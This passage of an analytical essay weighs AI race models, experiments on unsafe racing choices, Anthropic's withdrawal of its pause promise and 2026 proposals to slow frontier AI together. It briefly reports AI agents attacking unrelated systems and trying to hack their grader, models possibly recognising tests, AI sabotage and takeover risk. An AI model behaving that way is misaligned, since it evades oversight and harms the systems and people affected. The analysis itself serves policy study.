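Requiring more safety work has the same drawback. When every lab must spend 25 percent of its compute on safety instead of 5 percent, they put all the rest into capability research, and the risk falls only to 54 percent. The White House accord of September 2026 provides for safety audits but does not limit speed, and Gan therefore expects it to do little to slow the labs.

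More surprisingly, if every lab in the model publishes its capability findings immediately, the labs slow to the same pace as under a common rule. No lab can get ahead, because each lab's advances move the whole industry's frontier along with its own. Gan warns that real releases come late and leave out much private research, and that foreign rivals can read them too.

### When rivals can see each other

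In Gan's model, labs set their research shares once, so none can slow down provisionally. But the heads of two leading labs have described their choice as conditional. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would favour a pause if every competitor joined. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added such an agreement was very hard to enforce. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, start from this exchange and ask why coordination would be hard.

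The model has two firms, each of which advances its technology until it stops for good. The hazard λ depends only on how far the leader has advanced, and it disappears once both firms have stopped. In the simplest version, a firm's profit grows at rate α as its own technology advances and shrinks at rate β as its rival's advances. A firm whose rival has already stopped should stop once λ reaches α.

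Suppose both firms reach this point and can observe each other perfectly. If one stops, the other sees it, has no reason to continue alone, and stops too. The first firm can count on this, so it can stop without an agreement. In any equilibrium, the firms go no further than this point. They still go further than is in their common interest, because when they advance together, each firm's profit grows only at the rate α − β. With the paper's example values of 0.5 for α and 0.25 for β, they stop at a hazard of 0.5, although they would jointly prefer to stop at 0.25.

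Cooperation can fail if a firm learns only later that its rival has stopped. In the example, where λ is 1 and the discount rate is 0.1, racing until disaster becomes an equilibrium if the news takes more than 15 units of time on average. If the unit is a year, firms could easily learn sooner than that, but the example assumes a hazard far above what either firm could gain by continuing. With a smaller hazard, firms would have to learn sooner to rule out this equilibrium.

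A firm may also fear that its rival would never stop. If the firms trust each other too little, every equilibrium ends in disaster, while with enough trust two rational firms almost certainly stop. At levels of trust in between, better monitoring can do harm, because each firm may be tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped. In one example, each firm sees only an 8 percent chance that its rival is rational. If news that a rival has stopped takes more than about 2.3 units of time to arrive, waiting for it is too dangerous, and the two firms can still stop together. At somewhat shorter delays, waiting becomes attractive and both race to disaster. When the delay is below about 0.6, a firm can safely stop first.

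Armstrong and colleagues found that information made a race more dangerous, while here it mostly makes one safer, because the two results concern different kinds of knowledge. A lab has a reason to hurry if it learns that a rival is close behind, and a reason to stop if it learns that the rival has stopped. A monitoring scheme that reveals both could make a race either safer or more dangerous.

In a second paper, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let the firms change speed at any time and resume after a pause. Safety advances at a fixed speed g, measured as a fraction of a firm's maximum development speed. Catastrophe is possible only while the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety. Pacing means advancing no faster than safety does.

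Whether the firms race or pace depends on the effective hazard, the constant rate that would lower the payoff from racing as much as the actual, rising hazard does. If it is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain pacing. If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and permanent racing is not. In between, both are equilibria, and two firms can end up racing although each would prefer that both pace. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If g, the rate at which safety advances, is 0.9 instead, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so faster safety research makes voluntary restraint easier.

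The firms in this model care about a catastrophe only because it would end their own profits, so they might not cooperate even when the hazard is far too high for everyone else.

Secrecy also makes pacing harder. If a lab keeps new models internal for a time L before release, it can race unnoticed and build a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival responds. For intermediate hazards, pacing lasts only if L is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside evaluator working inside the labs, such as the nonprofit METR, could shorten this delay by reporting on models before release.

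### Whether the danger itself restrains anyone

In both papers by Fudenberg and Koh, firms hold back if the danger is large enough. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes the opposite. Its players lose so much by coming second that they deploy as if the danger did not exist, however large it is. The papers disagree about what a lab's restraint can change. The size of the catastrophe matters a great deal if a rival would stop on seeing the lab stop, but it gives the lab no reason to hold back if the rival would cause the catastrophe anyway.

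Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find both situations in a single model, where firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. Reaching AGI has a positive expected value for the firms if their number is below a critical level, but they keep racing above that level even though the expected value is negative. Dziuda explains that a firm would suffer from a catastrophe whether or not it raced, so it may as well try to win.

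The critical number of firms also determines whether more resources, such as computing power, raise or lower the risk of catastrophe. Firms with more resources always develop AGI sooner, but when there are few firms, development may also be safer because some of the extra resources go into safety. A limit on chips could then increase the risk. Policies that improve welfare in some versions of the model include consolidation and a cautious public developer.

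The paper predicts a larger effect from one firm's restraint than Gan's does. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of its three authors work, a firm that credibly commits to slower and safer development should cause its competitors to slow down too, which can leave all of them better off. In Gan's baseline, rivals ignore a small step of this kind and respond only partly to a large one. The two models therefore differ on how much rivals would respond, which matters most to a lab considering such a promise, and there are no data yet to decide between them.

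### Experiments with people and language models

Race models usually assume that the players calculate correctly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people actually behave. They recruited participants online, paired them to play rival companies and analysed the choices of 338 people.

In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5, and Unsafe also earned more points immediately. After five rounds, the race had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. The player in front then won 100 points, or the two split them if they were tied. But a winner could lose everything. The probability of this rose with the share of Unsafe choices, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. At the 90 percent maximum, in a typical race of nine rounds,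 two players who always chose Unsafe could expect about 7 points each, compared with 59 each for two who always chose Safe.

People often chose Unsafe even at the highest risk. The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful at 90 percent risk than at 60, and that their general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction.

A later exploratory analysis showed that players responded to each other. If two players were level and had both played Safe, one player's switch to Unsafe nearly doubled the odds that the other would choose Unsafe in the next round. The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. Falling behind made Unsafe choices more likely after both players had played Safe, but this result was statistically significant only when the analysis included each player's first choice. After a player's own Unsafe move, the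 relationship weakened or reversed.

These results make it more plausible that restraint and recklessness both spread between rivals. However, participants raced even though the player who took a risk bore all the harm from a setback. The experiment therefore leaves out the hazard externality, and it did not test whether people would race harder or hold back more if one player's choices could ruin both. Company boards may also behave differently from strangers playing a short game for small sums.

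Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the same game and compared 60 sequences of play from each with 340 from the human participants. In the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time. The models ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Claude Opus 5 at 33 percent. Strategies varied widely from person to person, while most models kept to a narrow range.

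In races with three to five players, adding competitors had no consistent effect. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33 percent of the time when it was last and 20 percent when it was leading. When the prompt described its company's chief as tolerant of risk, the pattern reversed, and it chose Unsafe 50 percent of the time when last and 63 percent when leading.

The models may not have understood the game. In a separate test, a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, correctly answered 97 percent of questions about the rules, but only 37 percent of those about the current state of the race and 17 percent of those requiring expected-payoff calculations. In some versions, its choices also changed when the two actions were renamed, although the game stayed the same. Pham and colleagues therefore treat their results as exploratory. The results are poor evidence of how AI companies would behave, or of how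 AI systems would act if companies relied on them for such decisions.

### Whom a race model can advise

A race model is only partly an analysis for a single decision maker. Each lab in it takes account of its rivals, but the labs are usually identical, and the modeller chooses their aims. Advising a real lab to race because racing is the model's equilibrium would only restate those assumptions. The model is more useful to someone who can change the rules, such as a legislature that can impose a common limit or a group of labs that can agree on outside monitoring.

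For policymakers, the most robust result is that a common rule can lower risk in ways that separate decisions cannot. This holds across the main variations of Gan's model as long as safety research is reasonably productive. How strict the rule should be is much less certain, and so is the advice on chips, mergers and transparency. None of these models is known to have influenced a law, an official decision or a company's policy, and several are only a few months old.

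A single lab can still use a race model to find out which facts its decision depends on. In one example from *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the effective hazard is 0.9 and racing and pacing are both equilibria. The leading lab slows to the speed of safety until its rival catches up. If the rival then keeps racing, the leader resumes too, having lost 1.5 percent of its expected profit. If the rival joins in, the leader gains about 7 percent by the paper's formulas. The attempt is therefore worthwhile if the rival has more than about a one-in-six chance of joining in.

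The lab would have to replace nearly every number in this example with its own estimates, including how large its lead is and how soon it would notice that a rival was still racing. It would also need to be free to speed up again, which an unconditional promise to pause would rule out.

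## A lab's decision: why Anthropic gave up its promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic, the frontier lab that makes the Claude models, promised to stop developing more capable models whenever its safeguards were not ready for them. It withdrew the promise in February 2026, mainly because it thought that stopping while rivals continued might make the world less safe. Its published reasoning is an analysis for a single decision maker, though without numbers, and it clearly influenced policy because Anthropic wrote it into the policy itself.

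### The promise and its exceptions

The promise was part of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Anthropic (2023) modelled the first version on the American government's biosafety levels for dangerous biological materials. Each AI Safety Level (ASL) paired a set of dangerous capabilities with the protections they required. Claude 2, the company's model at the time, was at ASL-2. A model that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, for instance by helping people make biological weapons, would need the stricter ASL-3 protections.

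Anthropic promised to test for such capabilities at least every three months, and also each time a model's effective compute, which also counts improvements in training methods, grew fourfold. It designed the tests to give a warning before a model became dangerous. If a model triggered the warning and the next level's protections were not ready, the company would stop training until they were. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's statement for the British government, describes the commitment to pause as perhaps the policy's most notable aspect and stresses that the company was acting unilaterally.

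In a footnote to its 2023 policy, Anthropic wrote that if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". The policy allowed an exception for an extreme emergency, for example if a rogue state's reckless AI development was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. Even then, the company would loosen its rules only in consultation with governments.

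A year later, the second version made this exception much broader, as Williams and Freund of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The broader exception also appears in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). If another developer passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous threshold without equivalent protections, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". It would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the American government to regulate.

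This nearly reversed the 2023 footnote, but it too appeared in a footnote. The opening page still presented the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Many people thought the promise was binding, and Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for not correcting them.

### What replaced it

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks every frontier lab should do.

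| What the AI can do | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for all frontier labs |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Help expert teams make new and far deadlier weapons | Extend those protections to more uses, and advise policymakers on the threats | Make the same argument for well-resourced attackers, probably with RAND level 4 security |
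| Sabotage the work of a company that relies on it | Report on the AI's capabilities, the monitoring and the risk | Make a strong argument that the AI will not do so in ways that make a later catastrophe much more likely |
| Automate or greatly accelerate the work of top research teams | Pursue ambitious security research, keep logs of all critical development work, and publish reports with outside review | Make a strong argument that covers state-backed attackers, the lab's own staff and the AI itself, probably with RAND level 4 security |

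Anthropic's biggest concession concerns security. Anyone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can run the model without its developer's safeguards. RAND, an American research institute, defines five levels of security for weights, and level 4 should stop most thefts by states. Version 2.2 had required security against state-level thieves before Anthropic could train or deploy a model that dramatically accelerated AI research. Version 3.0 includes that standard only in its recommendations for the industry.

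Appendix A of the policy contains three commitments that depend on competitors. Two of them can require a delay:

- If Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.
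- If one competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but will not necessarily delay.

The commitment for a company in the lead resembles the pause Bostrom found most attractive, in which the leading developer uses up its lead on precautions. But Appendix A requires no delay in a close race against a careless rival, which is the situation Anthropic gave as its reason for rewriting the policy. It also requires no delay when the evidence about rivals is unclear, and Anthropic concedes that it often won't know which situation it is in.

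In exchange, the company took on new reporting duties. Every three to six months, it must publish a risk report that assesses the overall danger from its models, including some used only internally, and explains why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. If it defends a decision partly on the grounds that other companies' models already pose a danger, it must compare its precautions with theirs and describe what it has done to promote regulation. When that defence plays a major role, the report needs approval from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that the company consults about the policy.

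Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) is one such assessment. The company argues, for example, that its models are very unlikely to have severe and pervasive harmful tendencies that it has not noticed. One limitation it lists is that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, which would make good behaviour in those tests less reassuring.

Anthropic must also publish a safety roadmap with ambitious but nonbinding goals, and report whether it meets them. It met one in October 2026, nearly three months early, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. The goal was to build an internal method that could get past Anthropic's safeguards against chemical and biological weapons at least as well as the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays to find weaknesses in them.

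### What later versions changed

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026 without restoring the promise. In April it explained that it was free to pause whenever it thought fit, and had been under version 3.0 too. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) adds that the company "would strongly consider pausing" even in cases outside Appendix A, but this is a statement of intent that leaves the decision entirely to the company.

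Outside oversight became somewhat stronger. Version 3.0 required an outside review only if a report covered a highly capable model and left out information that mattered for judging the risk. Since late April, the trust has been able to request a review at any time, and it must approve the reviewers. In July, however, Anthropic stopped guaranteeing that all staff with regular clearance could read the unredacted reports, and instead guaranteed access for at least 200 employees.

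The July revision also changed the definition of a highly capable model, which determines when Anthropic may have to delay. A model now qualifies if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automated research. If better chips and methods normally make AI training nine times as effective in a year, doubling the speed would mean two years' progress in one, or an 81-fold gain.

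Anthropic does not count the threshold as crossed if AI only keeps progress from slowing down, because progress might then continue at the same pace. AI could therefore do much of the company's research without triggering either commitment to delay. Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as the current policy on 2 December 2026.

### The decision as an actor analysis

Williams and Freund describe three options for Anthropic: keep the promise and pause, keep it and use the exception when the time came, or drop it openly. In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) mentions another. The company had never fully defined the protections for ASL-4 and above, so it could have defined them to be easy to meet. It rejected this option, which it thought would betray the policy's purpose.

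The case against pausing is that rivals would carry on. If they did, Anthropic argues, the least careful companies would determine how fast AI advances, while the more careful ones could no longer study safety effectively or use their work for the public good. Anthropic's decision relied on a forecast, since it says this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

A simple inequality shows how much the forecast has to establish. Suppose that a pause removes a share s of the total hazard, but raises the remainder by a fraction x because careless labs gain influence and the pausing lab contributes less to safety. The pause increases the danger only if (1 − s)(1 + x) is greater than 1, which means

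x > s/(1 − s).

If the pause removes a third of the hazard, the remainder must grow by more than 50 percent for the pause to do harm. If it removes a tenth, growth of just over 11 percent is enough. A very careful lab therefore has a better case for continuing than an average one, because it creates less of the hazard. In Gan's model, where the labs are equally careful and x is never above zero in the main scenario, one lab's restraint lowers the risk substantially. Neither the new policy nor its announcement gives an estimate of s or x.

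Four premises in Anthropic's reasoning are empirical, and the evidence for them is uneven.

**Rivals would not follow.** This premise is plausible, though companies that want to continue have an interest in believing it. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both suggested that no company can slow down without help from regulators, but they have also expressed support for a pause that everyone joined. The race models disagree about how rivals would respond to one lab's restraint.

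**A lab needs to stay at the frontier to do useful safety work.** In 2023, Anthropic expected to spend a pause developing the missing protections while customers kept using its existing models. It told the British government that it could use those models to develop safety features for the next level. A lab would lose more in a longer pause, because its models would fall behind those that needed studying and its revenue would probably fall.

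**One company cannot provide the strictest protections by itself.** Anthropic cites a RAND report's conclusion that level 5 security, meant to stop the world's most capable hackers, is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies. This is good evidence about level 5 but weaker evidence about level 4, the standard that Anthropic moved into its recommendations. Anthropic did warn in its old policy, however, that the most dangerous models might need more than level 4.

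**Governments will not impose a common rule in time.** Anthropic described the political climate in early 2026 as hostile to regulation. Such a judgment can go out of date within months, so a company that relies on it should keep checking it.

The reasoning is tractable as an argument but not as a calculation, because nobody has measured the quantities that matter most. The advice also isn't robust, because the same reasoning would favour pausing if a six-month pause had a decent chance of getting the other labs to pause too and meant losing little influence.

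### The case for dropping the promise

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, told *Time* that it did not make sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", a remark also quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. This explains why a company might decline to pause, but it does not fully explain why Anthropic gave up the promise in February, before the promise had forced it to stop and when it already had an exception for careless rivals.

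A better reason is that the promise distorted the company's judgment of its own models. If declaring a model dangerous triggers a ruinous pause, the people assessing it have a strong reason to find that it falls just short of dangerous. Williams and Freund report that this was one justification for the change. The exception would have similarly tempted the company to argue that its own contribution to the danger was small when it was not.

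This temptation matters most when test results are unclear, as they increasingly were. By early 2026, Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that it was high. Anthropic also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. The company had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act, but with evidence this unclear, a pause might have looked like an overreaction.

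A similar problem arose with automated research. On 10 February, Anthropic judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet fully replace an entry-level researcher, but admitted that ruling this out required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed that threshold and kept only a much higher one. Defenders of the change can cite this difficulty as proof that the old thresholds did not work, while critics can reply that a company close to a limit should not be the one to move it.

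Another argument is that a company should set goals it can reach. Anthropic credits the old policy with making it build better filters against dangerous requests, a task that was difficult but feasible. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, has emphasised how much effort even the ASL-3 protections took. A target that staff consider impossible gives them little guidance about what to do next, and may draw effort away from smaller improvements that would reduce the risk more. This argument supports adding the roadmap, but a company could publish achievable goals and still promise not to train a model it could not secure.

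### Does the argument excuse every lab?

The most common objection to this kind of reasoning is that every lab can use it. If each lab continues because the others would, they all race, and each can argue that it is not to blame.

Anthropic has relied on two different arguments, and the objection is much stronger against one than the other. The exception in version 2.2 assumed that the company would add little to a danger that others had already created. Any lab can make this argument, however reckless it is. Suppose that ten labs each create a hazard of 0.02. Each can truthfully say that it accounts for only a tenth of the total, but together they create an 18 percent chance of catastrophe. A hazard of 0.02 is also not small by any ordinary standard, since if the catastrophe is human extinction, a 2 percent chance means more than 160 million expected deaths.

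Version 3.0 adds the argument that without a careful lab, the others would be more dangerous. This does not hold for a reckless lab, because the world would be safer without it, so the argument does not justify racing by every lab. But most labs probably consider themselves more responsible than their rivals, and outsiders cannot easily check. All of them will therefore find the argument appealing, even though it is valid only for the most careful one.

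Rivals respond to what Anthropic writes, although it is fair to reply that its restraint would not stop anyone else. Eleven other companies have adopted frameworks like the Responsible Scaling Policy, and Anthropic counts the policy's influence on OpenAI and Google DeepMind among its successes. If a strong promise encouraged others to make promises, withdrawing it may encourage them to withdraw theirs. Williams and Freund fear that other companies will weaken their commitments without adding reports or roadmaps of their own. A complete actor analysis would count this risk against the decision, but Anthropic's published reasoning barely considers it.

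### Who judges, and who can rely on the result

Anthropic decides whether it has a significant lead, whether its rivals are careful and whether its own precautions are adequate. It has a large financial interest in the answers, and by late October 2026 it had filed to sell shares to the public. It also sets the goals in its roadmap and assesses its own progress, which Williams and Freund compare to "grading its own homework". For the October goal, for example, the company chose the target and the comparison, then announced that it had succeeded.

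The old policy had much the same weakness, since the chief executive and a designated safety officer judged whether safeguards were adequate, and the board could change the rules. The new reports give outsiders more to criticise, and the trust's power to order a review is a real check if the trust uses it. But under the old policy, a finding that the safeguards were inadequate was supposed to stop the company, whereas the new one allows a release even after a damning report, provided that the company explains why.

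Dropping a definite promise to pause also affects rivals. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, a firm can risk stopping first if it trusts its rival to follow. A rival has little reason to trust a promise that a company may withdraw when competition intensifies, because that is when the rival would need to rely on it. Anthropic could always revise its policy, so the old promise was probably less reassuring than it looked.

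A conditional promise such as "we will stop if you do" can be more useful than an unconditional one, since it gives the rival a reason to stop. Appendix A contains a commitment of roughly this form, but it applies only once every relevant competitor already has strong precautions. While it would require two careful labs to remain careful, two careless labs could both adopt it and never have to improve. To change that, a lab would have to go first for a limited time, or make a promise that takes effect as soon as its rivals sign the same one.

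The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its counterpart to Anthropic's policy, let OpenAI lower its safeguards if it confirmed that another developer had released a highly dangerous system without comparable safeguards. But OpenAI had to announce the change, conclude that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and remain more protective than the rival. These conditions are stricter than those in Anthropic's old footnote, which set no minimum. They would still let OpenAI lower its safeguards most of the way to a very careless rival's level, and OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met them.

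Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about version 3.0 but became more positive. They think dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. But they had already doubted that the company would ever pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise it would not keep. They conclude that whether the change does good overall depends on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies react.

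Their preference for honesty is reasonable, but it does not show that Anthropic had to choose between the old promise and none. The company could have promised a pause of fixed length, for example, or one that would end if no rival joined within a few months. Williams and Freund themselves suggest less demanding commitments, such as a minimum budget for the roadmap's safety goals or a rule that the board must approve the release of the most capable models.

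### What a planner would see

A planner model cannot determine whether Anthropic should pause, but it can show that individually defensible choices may add up to a level of danger that no lab wants, as in the example of the three labs. Mowshowitz (2026) remarks of Anthropic, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, that it is possible to be the best of the available alternatives and still not be good enough.

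Version 3.0 comes close to putting the two kinds of analysis side by side. Its recommendations for the industry describe what would keep the risk low if every lab complied. This is a planner's question, although Anthropic did not derive the recommendations from a model or weigh them against the downsides of delay. The company's own plan describes what it is willing to do without assurance that other labs will comply. A common rule would have to supply roughly the difference between the two, which Anthropic has committed to discussing in its risk reports.

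Williams and Freund argue that if collective action is the real obstacle, Anthropic should by its own logic push harder for strong regulation, and that its efforts in early 2026 fell short. Anthropic's chief executive has since called for labs to slow down together, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes principles for legislation.

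## The 2026 proposals to slow down together, and who can carry out each part

In July 2026, two months before Amodei's first essay on pacing, 1,171 employees of frontier labs signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then advance faster than anyone can understand or control. They asked the American government to help make a joint slowdown possible by supporting an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

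The signatories wanted the option to slow AI development later to gain time, which they said the world currently lacks. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Planner models leave out the step of creating this option because, in them, someone can already set the speed of development.

The employees' reasoning matches that of a race model, though they cite no model of either kind. They argue that every company and every country faces intense pressure not to slow down alone. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, added that the statement helps establish common knowledge that labs may need to coordinate. This could be useful even if the government does nothing. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms need trust before they stop, and that trust is easier to build once each lab knows that senior people at its rivals want a way to slow down. Schulman also hoped that labs would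 start designing the tools before the government got involved.

### Four ways to limit speed

A week after the statement, AI Futures Project published *How to pace the US frontier*, which tentatively proposes four options for the American government. The group wrote it in less than a week.

The simplest proposal is a pause, in which the government would require labs to spend all their compute on running existing models for outside customers, leaving none for training new ones. Labs could still stockpile training data beforehand, and their staff could still find more efficient ways to run models. The group regards a pause as a stopgap until the government is ready to enforce rules that allow some training.

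Under minimum compute shares, a lab would spend at least 70 percent of its compute on outside customers and at least 25 percent on safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for capability research. Auditors with extensive access would check the shares. Labs would also have to agree not to train on customers' data or buy AI-generated data, since otherwise a nominal customer could do part of the training work for them.

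Regulators would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, because much research is both. The group would make labs publish the code and results of the work that counts towards the 25 percent. A lab that passed off capability research as safety research would then pay the whole cost and share the benefit with all its rivals. Gan's labs slow down for a similar reason when they publish their findings. But labs may keep their best methods out of experiments they have to publish, which would make the safety research less relevant to their real models. The group therefore suggests starting with a minimum of about 5 percent and raising it once the scheme works.

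Gan's formulas give a rough estimate that if every lab followed the full shares throughout the takeoff period, takeoff would last about 33 months instead of 18, and the risk of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 12 percent. The AI Futures Project assumes that the published safety research would also advance capabilities, by as much as another 5 percent of compute would. In that case, takeoff would last 28 months and the risk would be about 19 percent. Most of the benefit depends on the limit on capability research, since requiring 25 percent for safety without such a limit lowers the risk only to 54 percent. All these figures depend on Gan's assumption about how much a lab learns from extra safety compute, which nobody has measured.

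Another option would bar labs from using an AI model in their own research until nine months after it finished training. This would matter most if AI were rapidly speeding up AI research, so people who doubt this will happen have less reason to object. The public would also get each new model before its developer could use it to build the next one. The lag slows progress more at higher capability levels, while compute shares slow it mainly at lower ones. The group thinks time is worth more at higher levels, because more capable AI can help with safety research. But auditors would have to decide which uses of a model count as AI research. The group advises the government to adopt either the lag or the compute shares, not both.

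The last option is a monthly risk cap. Outside assessors would estimate the existential risk from each company's operations over a coming period, and the government would forbid any company from exceeding a set amount. A lab with a safer method could go faster, and one that caught its model misbehaving would have a reason to withdraw it rather than just slow down. The group considers this the best option if officials carry it out well. But it depends on the assessors' judgment, which companies would try to influence, and a hostile government could use biased assessments to punish a company it disliked. A compute share would be harder to abuse in this way because it is the same for everyone.

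### Where the 75 percent comes from

The AI Futures Project illustrates the cap with numbers it gives "for the sake of example". In its example, assessors judge that takeoff at full speed would last 18 months and carry a 75 percent risk of an irreversible AI takeover, and that the cap could reduce that risk to about 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China. The group says that each of three frontier companies could then incur an average risk of roughly 1 percent a month.

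These numbers are judgments, and the group says it is highly uncertain about both the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of aligning AI. The monthly figure is also rough, because it depends on how long takeoff lasts. A 40 percent risk corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 0.51, or 0.17 for each company. At 1 percent a month, a company would reach 0.17 in 17 months. If the cap stretched takeoff to 30 months, the average would have to be below 0.6 percent a month. Even that is enormous by ordinary standards, and the group points out that American aviation rules limit the chance of a catastrophic failure to one in a billion per flight hour.

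Gan took the 18 months, the 75 and 40 percent figures, and the three companies from this example. Gan's results therefore show what follows from the group's judgments but are not evidence that the judgments are right.

The group chose a target of 40 percent, which the United States might reach alone. A planner in charge of the whole world would have no reason to settle for that. The group puts the American lead over China at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because Chinese labs learn so much from American models and methods. The United States could tighten the cap if China introduced similar rules and relax it if China sped up.

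The proposal is therefore an actor analysis for the American government, though it depends on forecasts and guesses. The group used its own AI Futures Model, which projects the growth of capabilities, to estimate how much the rules would slow progress. Unlike Jones and Bostrom, the group does not weigh the risk against the benefits of reaching advanced AI sooner, because it chose to focus on reducing existential risk.

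The group believes the government could require companies to slow down now, with little preparation, though some measures, such as creating an agency with the power to compel audits, may need Congress. In August, its members agreed that aggressive pacing should start once labs would rather dismiss all their human software engineers than give up AI. Their median forecasts for that point ranged from 2027 to 2030. They disagreed about whether to start immediately, but all supported a moderate trial.

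### Amodei's three steps

In his September essay, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

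Amodei adds that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He thinks an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. This is a claim about safety productivity, which most of the planner and race models also depend on. He supports it by arguing that researchers can learn more from today's models, but he gives no estimate.

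He proposes three steps, which labs and governments need not take in order:

- **Embedded evaluators:** each lab gives a team of outsiders access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
- **Democratic coordination:** labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- **Global coordination:** democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

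Anthropic committed itself to embedded evaluators regardless of what its rivals did, and asked governments to require the same of other frontier labs. Coordination among democracies requires the other labs to take part, and governments too, because some agreements between competitors are legally difficult. Global coordination depends most on China's participation.

The only step Anthropic could take alone does not by itself slow anything down. Evaluators let others check a promise to slow down, which matters little until somebody makes one. In the three-lab example at the start, the 4 points are still available only through coordination.

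Parekh (2026) reports in *AI*, a newsletter post about the two essays, that the heads of OpenAI, xAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft responded favourably within hours, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed. The favourable responses did not commit their companies to anything.

### What Amodei wants in law

Amodei's November sequel outlines a law for companies at or near the frontier. Parekh summarises its five principles:

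- Labs assess the risks each time they start training a frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
- The government or licensed outsiders test the models, with the power to block both releases and training.
- Outside evaluators work inside each lab.
- A lab waits before it uses a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
- Above certain capability thresholds, labs may not train or deploy a model without matching gains in safety and security.

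Amodei wants this law to set a minimum that individual states can exceed in most areas. Companies that complied would still be liable for harm they caused by failing to take reasonable care. He continues to reject a pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable".

Amodei calls the waiting period a speed limit. He proposes 60 to 90 days for the law, and Anthropic has adopted 14 days. During that time, the company can use a new frontier model for safety and security work but not for research on making future models more capable. The AI Futures Project's nine-month lag also starts when training ends, so Amodei's proposed legal wait is between a fifth and a third as long, and Anthropic's own is about a twentieth as long.

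The effect of a wait depends on how often a lab finishes a better model. If it finishes one every four months, a 14-day wait would keep its researchers on the previous model for about 11 percent of the time, a 60-day wait for half of it and a 90-day wait for three quarters. A nine-month lag would keep them two or three models behind. Anthropic's version is therefore mostly a trial of the procedure, which is still useful if Congress is to write something stricter.

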